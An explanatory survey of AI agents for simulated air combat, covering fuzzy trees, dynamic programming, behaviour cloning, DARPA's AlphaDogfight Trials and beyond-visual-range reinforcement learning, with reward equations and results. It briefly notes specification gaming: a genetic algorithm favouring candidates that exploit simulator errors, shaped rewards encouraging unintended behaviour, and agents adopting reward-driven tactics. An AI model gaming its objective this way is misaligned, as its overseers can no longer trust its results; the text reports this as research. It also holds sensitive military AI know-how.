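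Chance makes this harder, because the same script can win one fight and lose the next. Toubman designed two rewards to improve the feedback. The one meant to give more frequent feedback did no better than a simple reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, but the one meant to give more stable feedback raised win rates by 12.6 per cent. Against two opponents, agents that started with weights learned in two-against-one fights reached their best level sooner and fought better than agents that started without them.

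People can read the finished scripts, and the hand-written rules give the agent a minimum level of competence from the start. The rules also limit what the agent can learn, because it can find a better combination of rules but not a manoeuvre that no rule contains. Readable rules do not guarantee realistic behaviour. Toubman judged the generated scripts only moderately valid after instructors had compared them with hand-made ones.

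### Genetic fuzzy trees

If an ordinary rule defines "close" as less than 2 km, an agent may behave quite differently at 1.99 km and at 2.01 km. *Fuzzy logic* replaces this sharp cutoff with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Gorton and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes an aircraft jink, or swerve suddenly, if an enemy is in pursuit and close. If "in pursuit" is 0.4 true and "close" is 0.7 true, "in pursuit and close" takes the lower value, 0.4. If the threshold for jinking is 0.5, the aircraft does not jink yet.

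The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with three levels each, such as near, medium and far, need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to cover every combination. A *fuzzy tree* uses several small sets of rules instead. Nine sets that each combine two values into one, again with three levels, need only 9 × 9 = 81 rules. However, the tree may miss effects that depend on a particular combination of inputs.

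Designers then have to choose the rules and decide where "close" begins and ends. Ernest and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm* for much of this. It tests a population of candidate trees in simulated missions, combines parts of the best ones, makes small random changes and repeats.

In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew in a simulator against ALPHA, the agent that Ernest and colleagues had built this way. Lee never shot it down, and it shot Lee down in every long fight. The result is impressive against an experienced opponent, but one pilot cannot try every tactic.

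A fuzzy tree has an advantage over a neural network because people can read its rules in words. But if the genetic algorithm has moved the start of "close" to 15 km, a pilot who reads the rule without checking the numbers will misunderstand it. The method also needs a simulator fast enough to test many candidates, and the algorithm will favour candidates that exploit the simulator's errors as readily as those that use good tactics.

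### Calculating the value of a position

The people who built AML wrote its scoring questions by hand. *Dynamic programming* calculates the value of each situation from the rewards that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

V*(s) is the value of situation s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. T is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose turning left gives no immediate reward but leads to a situation with a value of 6, while turning right gives a reward of 2 and leads to a situation with a value of 3. If γ is 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and turning right is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the agent should turn left even though turning right gives a larger immediate reward.

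The exact method soon becomes impractical. If six numbers describe a dogfight and each can take 50 values, the method has to cover more than 15 billion situations. *Approximate dynamic programming* calculates values for a sample of situations and fits a function that estimates the rest. Gorton and colleagues report that McGrew and colleagues used it for two-dimensional dogfights in 2010.

An analyst can map the estimated values and check, for example, that a position behind the opponent scores higher than one in front. But the map does not explain the scores in words, and the estimates may be poor in situations unlike those in the sample. The estimates also depend on how the designers expect the opponent to fly, because the opponent's behaviour is part of T.

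*Tree search* instead starts from the current situation and simulates possible moves, then possible replies, and so on. If each of two aircraft has five possible manoeuvres at each step, there are 25 combinations for one step and 390,625 for four. *Monte Carlo tree search* samples some of these possible futures, concentrating on the moves that have done well so far. Combined with neural networks, it beat professional players at the board game Go. Sommer and colleagues used a version in 2021 to make an aircraft avoid surface-to-air missiles in the wargame *Command*.

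A user can inspect the futures that a search simulated before choosing a move, including the opponent's expected replies. The main drawback is the computing time needed during the fight. At the speed Sun and Tan measured for a duel in the C++ version of BVR Sim, one copy of the simulator would need about 96 seconds to simulate 1,000 futures of ten seconds each. To keep up with a dogfight, a search therefore needs many processors or a simpler model of flight, which can cause it to rate a bad move as good.

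### Copying pilots

Some behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to describe. In *behaviour cloning*, a pilot flies a task while a computer records each situation and the pilot's response to it. Training then makes the policy's actions as close as possible to the pilot's:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{s \in D} L\bigl(\pi(s), \pi_{\text{pilot}}(s)\bigr)$$

D is the set of recorded situations, and L measures the difference between the two actions.

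When a policy trained on pilots' demonstrations flies by itself, a small error takes the aircraft somewhere the pilots never went, where the policy has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers, it will spend an average of 6.9 steps off course over a 39-step task. Over 78 steps the average is 24.2, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the steps off course by about three and a half. A policy that recovered at once would average only 0.4 steps off course over 39 steps and 0.8 over 78.

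DAgger (dataset aggregation) supplies the missing examples. The policy flies, an expert states what a pilot should have done in the situations the policy reached, and training starts again on the old and new examples together. The new examples include how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. The method takes much more of the expert's time, and judging the right stick movement for someone else's flight may be harder than flying.

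Dantas and colleagues used plain behaviour cloning for the pop-up attack, in which an aircraft approaches low, climbs, rolls and dives at a ground target. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew the attack 30 times in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. The group used 70 per cent of the recordings for training and validation and the rest for testing.

They compared a simple network, which uses only the present moment, with two other kinds, LSTM and GRU, which also use the four moments before it. Some networks received seven basic measurements, such as height, pitch and distance to the target. Others also received nine values for speed, rotation and acceleration. They then added as many as 150 artificial flights from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to produce new examples similar to its training data.

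The scores below are R², roughly the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that a network predicts. A perfect score is 1.

| Measurements | Network | Pilot's flights only | With 150 artificial flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Simple | 0.323 | 0.439 |
| Basic | LSTM | 0.672 | 0.681 |
| Basic | GRU | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| All | Simple | 0.726 | 0.397 |
| All | LSTM | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| All | GRU | 0.971 | 0.937 |

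Memory helped most when the networks had only the basic measurements, probably because a network with memory can work out speed and rotation from several measurements in a row. But it mainly helped them follow the shape of the manoeuvre, and their typical error was almost the same size as the simple network's.

Adding artificial flights helped the simple network when it received only some of the measurements, although adding only 7 or 15 slightly lowered its score. When the networks received all the measurements, the artificial flights made every network worse. These flights resembled the pilot's but did not match them exactly, so a network that could already predict the pilot well learned some of the errors in the artificial flights.

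Even the score of 0.971 does not show that the agent can carry out the attack. The test compared the network's commands with the pilot's at each moment of a recorded flight, so the network's mistakes never moved the aircraft off course. The recordings also cover only one starting point, so they do not show what the agent would do from another. Recording 30 flights takes much less work than writing rules for years, but it produces a neural network, and nobody can read from the network why it gives a particular command. Its designers can check it only by comparing its commands with the pilot's or by letting it fly.

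## Learning to dogfight: the AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, gave eight teams about a year to build agents for a dogfighting contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to a firm with four people. The contest ended in August 2020, so it tells us little about the newest agents, but it is still the best-documented case of agents learning to dogfight. The runner-up published its reward equations, the organisers described how they trained their own agents, and the last day is on video.

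The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to put such agents in real aircraft. The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the goal of the trials was to earn the respect of fighter pilots.

### The rules and the damage formula

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Every fight in the final was between two F-16s, and JSBSim calculated their flight. Agents could move the controls 50 times per simulated second and had perfect information about both aircraft. Each aircraft started with a health of 1. An agent won if its opponent ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet (about 300 m). If neither happened within 300 seconds,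 the fight was a draw.

An aircraft inside its opponent's weapon engagement zone lost health at a rate of

$$D(r) = \frac{3000 - r}{2500}\ \text{per second}, \qquad 500 \le r \le 3000$$

where r is the distance in feet.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time needed to destroy a fresh opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | (3000 − 500)/2500 = 1.0 | 1 second |
| 1,750 feet | (3000 − 1750)/2500 = 0.5 | 2 seconds |
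| 2,500 feet | (3000 − 2500)/2500 = 0.2 | 5 seconds |

A head-on pass covers all these distances very quickly. If the aircraft approach each other at a steady c feet per second and the attacker keeps its aim, the total damage is

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - r}{2500}\,\frac{dr}{c} = \frac{1250}{c}$$

If each aircraft flies at 625 feet per second (about 370 knots), c is 1,250. A perfect pass then lasts two seconds and does exactly 1 unit of damage, enough to destroy an undamaged opponent. Half of that damage comes in the last 0.6 seconds. An attacker that breaks off at 800 feet does only 0.77 units, so its opponent survives.

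A pursuer at the near edge of the control zone, 2,000 feet behind its opponent, needs 2.5 seconds of steady aim, and it first has to win a turning fight to get there. A head-on attack is possible as soon as the aircraft meet, but the opponent can do the same damage at the same time, so the pilot who aims better or breaks off later wins.

The simulator's own reward also gave more credit for early damage than for late damage, because it averaged the running total of damage over the whole fight.

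### How the organisers trained their own agents

APL gave the teams practice opponents of increasing skill. "Zombie" flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. "BUD FSM" recognised a few situations and had a scripted reply to each. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, it could slow down suddenly to force an overshoot. The most advanced opponent, AlphaMav, learned by self-play in a training system called the Coliseum, which works like this:

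1. The Coliseum keeps frozen copies of past agents.
2. The newest agent fights opponents drawn from this store. The draw favours stronger opponents, and the system estimates their strength with Elo ratings, a method from chess.
3. At intervals, the system checks how often the new agent wins.
4. If the win ratio reaches a set level, the system adds a frozen copy of the agent to the store, and the agent goes on training under a new version number.
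5. The system then makes the task one stage harder, until the agent is fighting under the full rules.

The store of past agents matters because an agent that fought only its latest copy could learn to beat one style of flying and forget how to beat others.

The stages in step 5 form a *curriculum*. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company that reached the semi-finals. In the first stage, the agent starts directly behind its opponent and only has to hold its aim to score. In later stages, it starts with a smaller advantage, then no advantage, then a disadvantage. In the hardest stage, it starts directly in front of the opponent.

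DeMay and colleagues preferred a curriculum to reward shaping. They warned that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour and limit what an agent can discover, and they thought a well-designed curriculum could make shaping unnecessary. Aurora's team, however, listed extra work on rewards as one of the drawbacks of a curriculum.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

Pope and colleagues relied heavily on reward shaping. They used four neural networks. Three were low-level policies that could each fly and fight alone, and the fourth, a *policy selector*, selected ten times a second which of them controlled the aircraft.

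The *control zone* policy earned rewards for pointing its nose at the opponent from behind, and for closing in from there. It lost points if the opponent got behind it or if it got so close that it might overshoot. The *aggressive shooter* and the *conservative shooter* earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any direction. All three policies gained points for hits and lost points for being hit or flying too low.

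The two shooters differed in how much reward they received for a hit at each distance. The rewards below follow from the team's equations and assume perfect aim.

| Distance | Simulator's damage per second | Aggressive shooter's reward | Conservative shooter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 feet | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,750 feet | 0.50 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 feet | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

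The aggressive shooter therefore learned to move in for shots that did more damage but left it open to a counterattack, while the conservative shooter learned to keep scoring from a distance. Inside 1,000 feet, both shooters' rewards fell almost to zero, even though the simulator's damage approached its maximum there. The selector also earned little for hits at close range. At 800 feet, it gained 0.09 for hitting the opponent and lost 5 for being hit, so its reward favoured turning away from a head-on exchange.

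### Soft actor-critic

The team trained all four networks with *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with two main parts. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* is a network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. Leaving out the discount factor, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

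The first term is the usual reward. The second contains the *entropy* 𝓗, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly, and α sets its weight. This term keeps the agent trying alternatives when it might otherwise settle on the first manoeuvre that works.

Suppose an agent can only turn left or right, and the critic assigns a value of 5 to the left turn and 4 to the right. The best policy turns left 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if α is 0.2.

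Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor flies, and the program stores each situation, action, reward and next situation in a large memory.
2. The program draws a batch of 256 stored steps.
3. For each step, it moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next situation. If the reward was 0.2, the next situation is worth 5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.15.
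4. It adjusts the actor to favour actions that the critic values highly, while allowing for the entropy term.
5. It adjusts α to keep the entropy near a chosen level.

The algorithm can learn from the same experience many times, which was useful because the flight simulation was slow. A machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards could run only 21 copies of the simulator at once. Even with this reuse, a low-level policy took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

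The shooters began every training fight with one aircraft already in the other's weapon engagement zone. Both aircraft had ten times the normal health, so the fight did not end after the first few hits. The first opponents were easy scripted ones. Once the agent was winning more often than it lost, the team added earlier versions of it, single low-level policies and imitations of other teams' agents. In all, the agent trained against itself and 30 other opponents, and it most often faced those that were hardest for it to beat.

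Switching between policies seems to have helped. In 100 test fights against each opponent, the version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final beat the aggressive shooter by 65 to 16 and the conservative shooter by 62 to 26, with the rest drawn. But these margins probably overstate the selector's advantage, because it had trained against single policies like these and the team picked this version out of 13 for doing best on this set of tests.

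The results were also sensitive to the hardware. Identical networks run on different graphics processors gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by truncating the numbers to a few decimal places.

### Heron Systems' agent

The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Much less is known about Falco, mostly from interviews with its developers. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), the company's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that the team had started with soft actor-critic but that its agents stopped improving. They improved again after the team switched, around February or March 2020, to *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that learns from recent fights and limits how much each update can change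 the policy.

Falco trained in a league of 102 agents. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article about the final, Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said the agents had different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. He credited this variety with making Falco robust against unfamiliar opponents.

| | Lockheed Martin | Heron Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Three policies and a selector | One learned policy for both flying and tactics |
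| Algorithm | Soft actor-critic | PPO |
| Control commands per second | 50 | About 10 |
| Reward | Several terms, different for each policy | Mainly angle and distance to the target |
| Training opponents | 30, plus itself | League of 102 agents |
| Training time | Up to a month per policy, then up to a week for the selector | About five weeks |

Heron counted at least four billion training steps. Each step was a short interval of time, although Aviation Week wrote of "billions of dogfights". If each lasted a tenth of a second, as Darcey thought, four billion steps come to nearly 13 years of flying, or about 1.3 million full-length fights. Darcey's figure was 31 years, so at least one of these numbers must be rough.

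The developers had several explanations for their success. In *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Host reports that Darcey credited reinforcement learning for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics. Bell thought the slower control rate also helped, because an agent that can correct its aim only ten times a second has to line up a smooth path in advance. These reasons are plausible, but the contest result can't show how much each one mattered, because the two finalists differed in design, algorithm, reward, control rate and training opponents.

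A single network is also harder to interpret than a hierarchy. Hussain and colleagues reported that Aurora chose a hierarchy partly because it made the agent's behaviour easier to explain, and that performance and interpretability were hard to balance. With Lockheed Martin's agent, an observer could at least see which of the three policies was controlling the aircraft.

### How the head-on attack emerged

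Falco became known for attacking head-on at the first merge, which nobody had programmed it to do. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvres that they could rarely get a steady shot at each other, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that fired head-on broke the stalemate and won more often, and Heron kept the agents that won.

This account fits the rules well, since a head-on pass could destroy an opponent in about two seconds. Falco's basic reward depended on the angle and distance to the target, and apparently not much on whether the target was facing towards Falco or away. Lockheed Martin's two shooters learned to attack head-on for a similar reason. The tactic was new to its developers, but the damage formula can explain it at least partly.

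It also suited a tournament in which no real aircraft were at risk. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, that Falco would take a shot at a neutral merge if it had a 51 per cent chance of a kill. An air force that fought this way could lose almost as many aircraft as it shot down. Bell added that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

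### The final tournament

The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the teams fought APL's agents, and on the second they fought each other. The first day counted for 20 per cent of the score and the second for 80 per cent, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). The top four teams went through to the last day, when each match had 20 fights, with neither side starting at an advantage.

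| Match | Winner | Loser | Kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-final | Lockheed Martin | PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final | Heron Systems | Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final | Heron Systems | Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |

Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final, but the fights were often close. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from further away, so they did less damage. Most fights ended in the first head-on exchange, and Falco often survived with very little health. Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspected that the tenfold health in training had led their agent to give too much weight to its next position, but the tiny reward for hits at that distance may also have contributed.

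It is less clear which agent was better at conventional dogfighting. Pope and colleagues reported that their agent usually gained the advantage if it survived the first exchange. Darcey recalled fights in which Lockheed Martin's agent avoided the head-on pass and Falco still got behind it. Each side had an interest in its own account, and too few fights lasted beyond the first exchange to show which agent was better. If damage had not increased so steeply at short range, Lockheed Martin's more frequent hits would have counted for more, and the result might have been different.

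### Five fights against a pilot

After the final, Falco fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger sat in a replica cockpit and wore a virtual-reality headset. A marker showed the opponent's position when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when Falco scored a hit.

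Falco won all five fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. Falco won the first four fights quickly, with accurate shots as the aircraft met.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that Banger survived longer with each fight. Banger changed tactics most sharply in the last one, turning hard out of the plane of the fight to get through the early merges, then taking the fight down towards the 1,000-foot floor. This was sensible because Heron's agents had flown into the floor in almost half of their defensive fights in earlier trials. But Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this, and Falco won again after a long turning fight at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity.

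This last fight is the best evidence that Falco could do more than shoot head-on, but it is only one fight. The conditions also partly favoured the pilot. Banger felt no g-forces, which can be exhausting; the squadron commander once went home to nap after enduring 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. Banger could also learn from one fight to the next, which the rules did not allow Falco to do. Five wins over one pilot cannot give a precise measure of Falco's skill.

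*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent was "one of four agents", including Falco, to beat the pilot in all five of their fights. The three victories besides Falco's attracted little attention. The four agents were far from equal, as Falco had beaten one semi-finalist 17–2 and the other finalist 16–4. If agents of such different strength all beat the pilot without losing a fight, Heron's design cannot be the main explanation for Falco's win. Either all four were far better than Banger under these rules, or the conditions they shared gave them a large advantage.

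### The pilot's disadvantages

The most important shared advantage was perfect information. Banger had to find the other aircraft and judge its movement by eye, and the displays only partly made up for this. DeMay and colleagues listed perfect information among the unrealistic features of the contest, and Darcey agreed that it gave Falco a great advantage. Dogfighting without it has remained difficult for trained agents. In a thesis, Greco (2026) found that agents became more sensitive to the details of their rewards, and more often flew badly, when part of the situation was hidden from them in a realistic simulation.

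Pilots' training rules also handicapped Banger. They forbid aircraft to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle of gunshots to 135 degrees, which rules out firing head-on. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. But Banger, unlike Falco, had spent years building habits around these rules. The damage formula also rewarded Falco most for attacking right up to the 500-foot limit.

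The weapon was also much easier to use than a real gun. The cone did damage instantly, so an agent never had to aim ahead of a crossing target to allow for the bullets' flight, and it did not have to decide when to fire. The squadron commander estimated that a pilot in a normal head-on merge would have about three seconds to aim and shoot while avoiding a collision, and considered such a shot unlikely to hit. Falco's precise control might make a hit more likely, but the trials could not test this.

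Adaptive Maneuvering Logic and ALPHA had already beaten pilots in simulators, but the trials showed that agents could learn to win fights by moving the aircraft's controls, without a list of manoeuvres to choose from. At the first event, in November 2019, the learning agents struggled to fly at all. Nine months later, the best of them were winning fights and controlling a detailed F-16 model with great precision. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the final for DARPA, said that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works" (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

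Banger viewed the head-on attack more favourably than the training rules might suggest, telling Aviation Week that in real combat against a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". The risk of a collision would be more acceptable with no pilot aboard. However, Darcey pointed out a problem with using Falco as a wingman. A human pilot would not fly such an attack, and if Falco acted on the assumption that its human partner would, it would respond badly when the partner turned away.

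## Learning to fight beyond visual range

The AlphaDogfight agents always knew where their opponent was, and they received the reward for a good shot a fiftieth of a second later. Beyond visual range, an agent may lose the enemy on radar, usually cannot see a missile flying towards it, and may wait minutes for its own missile to reach the target. It carries only a few missiles and cannot recall one after launch. Searching with radar can also reveal the aircraft, because an enemy can detect the transmissions.

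### Acting on incomplete information

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent observes the *state*, meaning everything that affects what happens next. Researchers call the harder case a *partially observable Markov decision process*. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, define it by seven parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = \langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma \rangle$$

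S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the probabilities of moving from one state to another, R the reward and γ the discount factor. Partial observability adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o|s), the probability of observing o when the true state is s. In a long-range fight, for example, the state includes the position of an enemy missile, but the agent may observe only the flash of its launch.

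The latest observation is then a poor basis for a decision. Suppose a sensor registers the flash for one second, and the missile averages 900 m/s. The missile has flown 18 km after twenty seconds and 36 km after forty. If nothing else has changed, the agent observes the same thing at both moments, although it may have time to turn away only at the earlier one.

The agent therefore needs a memory. The simplest method is to feed the network several recent observations at once, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous maneuver decision-making method based on reinforcement learning*, did with the current state and the three before it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) applies the same idea to noisy measurements. A *recurrent network* instead keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it with each observation:

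$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy then chooses its action from h. Suppose h is a single number, o is 1 during the flash and 0 otherwise, and h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + o_t. With one update per second, h is 1 at launch, 0.35 ten seconds later and 0.12 after twenty. So h still gives the policy the time since launch long after the flash has dropped out of a stack of four observations. The LSTM and GRU networks that copied a pilot's pop-up attack are more elaborate versions, with gates that control what is kept and overwritten. *Intelligent maneuver decision-making for UAVs using the TD3–LSTM reinforcement learning algorithm* adds an LSTM to a one-against-one agent that acts on uncertain information.

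In the example, the 0.9 didn't need training; only the later layers had to learn how to interpret h. Wang and colleagues found that this often works in full-sized networks too. They left the recurrent part at its random starting values and trained only the rest, which cut the number of weights to train by 47 to 70 per cent. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps and usually performed about as well as fully trained ones. The tasks were general benchmarks, not air combat, and they cite an earlier study in which untrained memory failed at counting, which might also be a problem for an agent that has to keep track of missiles.

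Designers can also give the agent information about past events so that it does not have to remember them. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an open simulator from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Its agents are never told where an enemy missile is, because a missile is too small for radar to track at long range. They receive the location, altitude and speed at launch and the time since launch, so even a network without memory can estimate where the missile might be.

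### Rewards that arrive minutes later

A missile in BVR Gym stays in the air for about two to four minutes. The table shows how much a hit after two minutes counts at the moment of launch if the discount factor is 0.99.

| Time between decisions | Decisions before the hit | Weight of the hit at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds (AlphaDogfight) | 6,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.4 seconds (BVR Sim) | 300 | 0.05 |
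| 5 seconds (AsaGym) | 24 | 0.79 |
| 10 seconds (BVR Gym duel) | 12 | 0.89 |

Making decisions less often helps an agent connect its actions to a delayed reward, but it cannot react to anything that happens between decisions. If the agent decides every ten seconds, an aircraft at 300 m/s flies 3 km before the next decision.

The delay between launching a missile and hitting the target also makes it hard to tell which of the agent's actions led to the hit, because by then the agent has turned, climbed and perhaps fired again. *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this delay as the main obstacle to learning when to launch, and adds launch rules written by experts. Scukins and colleagues went further in their duel and automated the launch, partly because an agent that experiments with firing wastes a missile each time it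 fires out of range.

### Detecting the enemy and approaching

An engagement starts with a search for the enemy. An agent that learned to search would observe uncertain radar contacts, choose where to look and whether to transmit, and earn reward for finding the enemy without revealing itself. The agents described below skip most of this step. BVR Gym assumes that the enemy's position is known, and AsaGym gives its agents a shared picture of all four aircraft. BVR Sim simulates detection and radar locks, but its policy cannot control the radar.

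Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, planned an agent that would handle most of an engagement. It would observe its fuel, remaining missiles and sensor status, and choose between patrolling, committing, firing, supporting a missile, breaking and aborting. The agents in Dantas's 2025 doctoral thesis, which Dantas and colleagues summarised in November 2026, learned mainly how to approach.

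In these two-against-two fights, the policy chooses a heading and an airspeed on the basis of 15 numbers: an angle difference, a distance and a speed difference for each pairing of a friendly aircraft (blue) with an enemy (red), and for the two friendly aircraft. The main part of its reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{n_B n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_R}\frac{|\theta(R_j,B_i)| - |\theta(B_i,R_j)|}{180^\circ}$$

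where n_B and n_R are the numbers of blue and red aircraft, and θ(B,R) is the angle between the nose of aircraft B and the direction to aircraft R. If a blue aircraft points 20 degrees away from a red one, and the red one points 110 degrees away from the blue one, that pair contributes (110 − 20)/180 = 0.5 before averaging. Two aircraft flying straight at each other contribute zero. A second term rewards extra speed relative to the nearest enemy, but only if the angles are already favourable.

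The agents receive this reward at every decision, so the feedback is no longer delayed. The reward also leaves out the missile, since neither a hit nor a loss changes the score directly and the policy does not decide when to fire. The agents learn to point their aircraft at enemies that are facing elsewhere, which is useful before a launch, but the reward would discourage them from turning away afterwards.

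Dantas and colleagues compared four learning algorithms, training each five times for 500,000 steps. PPO, the algorithm behind Falco, earned the most reward, both when it controlled only the leader and when one policy flew both aircraft. Soft actor-critic learned steadily but levelled off at a lower reward. TD3 improved early and then got worse, and A2C made little progress. PPO was also the slowest, at 6.8 hours per run with one learning aircraft, compared with 4.1 for A2C. All four ran almost entirely on a software library's default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

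Fights with PPO and soft actor-critic agents were the shortest, and these agents also earned high rewards. Dantas and colleagues took this as a sign of decisive victories, but they did not report win rates, which would have confirmed it or ruled it out. A fight ends when either side loses an aircraft, and the reward measures position, so short fights and high rewards do not show which side won.

### Deciding whether to launch

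In BVR Sim, the policy controls missile launches and observes the surrounding aircraft and missiles. Researchers can reward it for the outcome of a missile shot, dodging, surviving or winning, and penalise it for firing twice at the same target.

A good launch decision depends on the risk of being shot down as well as the probability of a kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a kill earns 1 point and being shot down loses 1 point. Firing now gives a 0.3 probability of a kill and a 0.1 probability of being shot down, for an expected score of 0.2. Waiting raises those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.5, for an expected score of 0.1. The agent should therefore fire now, even though a kill is only half as likely. The kill-probability model that Dantas and colleagues built for PoKER estimates only the chance of a kill, and the group has not yet included such an estimate in its agents' reward.

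Sun and Tan trained one PPO policy on the F-16 alone and another on five types of aircraft. Each policy then flew 960 duels in every type against a fixed rule-based opponent, with autopilot settings suited to the aircraft. The table also includes a rule-based pilot for comparison.

| Wins, per cent | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the F-16 | 53 | 47 | 22 | 80 | 32 | 47 |
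| PPO, trained on all five | 66 | 53 | 34 | 77 | 47 | 55 |
| Rule-based pilot | 32 | 4 | 11 | 44 | 9 | 20 |

Both learned policies had a better record than the rule-based pilot in every aircraft. With 960 duels, luck in the fights should shift a win rate by only about three percentage points. The F-16 results support this estimate. The "adapted" and "unadapted" autopilot settings happened to be the same for that aircraft, and the policy trained on it won 52.8 and 53.1 per cent of its duels in the two tests.

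Training on several aircraft appears to help even in the F-16, but another training run might give a different gap by chance. Sun and Tan had only summary figures left from these experiments, and they do not present them as a comparison of training methods. The figures also do not separate the effect of good launches from that of good flying. The reward rose during training in the two-against-two runs, but there was only one run per algorithm and no test of the finished policies, so this shows only that the simulator works with standard training software.

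### Supporting the missile

After launch, the agent may have to keep its radar on the target until the missile can guide itself. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the missile fails if the target moves more than 85 degrees off the launching aircraft's nose during this stage, so the agent can turn only partly away from danger.

The agent observes whether it has fired, the direction of its own missile and that missile's distance from the target. It learns only whether the enemy has launched a missile, not where that missile is or where it is heading. Every second, the agent chooses how hard to turn, how much to accelerate, how far to roll and whether to fire. Its only reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so supporting a missile earns nothing unless it changes the result.

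The agent's short memory may matter here. It holds four states at one-second intervals, which cover the last three seconds. Once the enemy's launch is older than that, the launch signal alone no longer indicates whether the missile has been flying for five seconds or fifty, so the agent has to judge from other clues when it can safely keep supporting its own missile.

### Turning away from a missile

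Scukins and colleagues trained agents to escape missiles launched from 40 to 80 km away. The agents flew at full throttle and chose a heading and an altitude. Their reward was zero until the end of the episode, when it equalled the smallest distance there had been between the aircraft and the missile. With two missiles in the air, the reward was based on the one that came closer.

The agents learned to dive, because denser air slows the missile, and to fly away from the launch point, so that the missile has to fly further. They kept a larger distance from one missile than from two, because a turn away from one may lead towards the other. Training took about a day on one desktop computer with a graphics card. The reward for a miss by 5 km is five times the reward for a miss by 1 km, although the aircraft survives both. The agent therefore learns to run as far as it can, even if a smaller detour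 would keep it in the fight.

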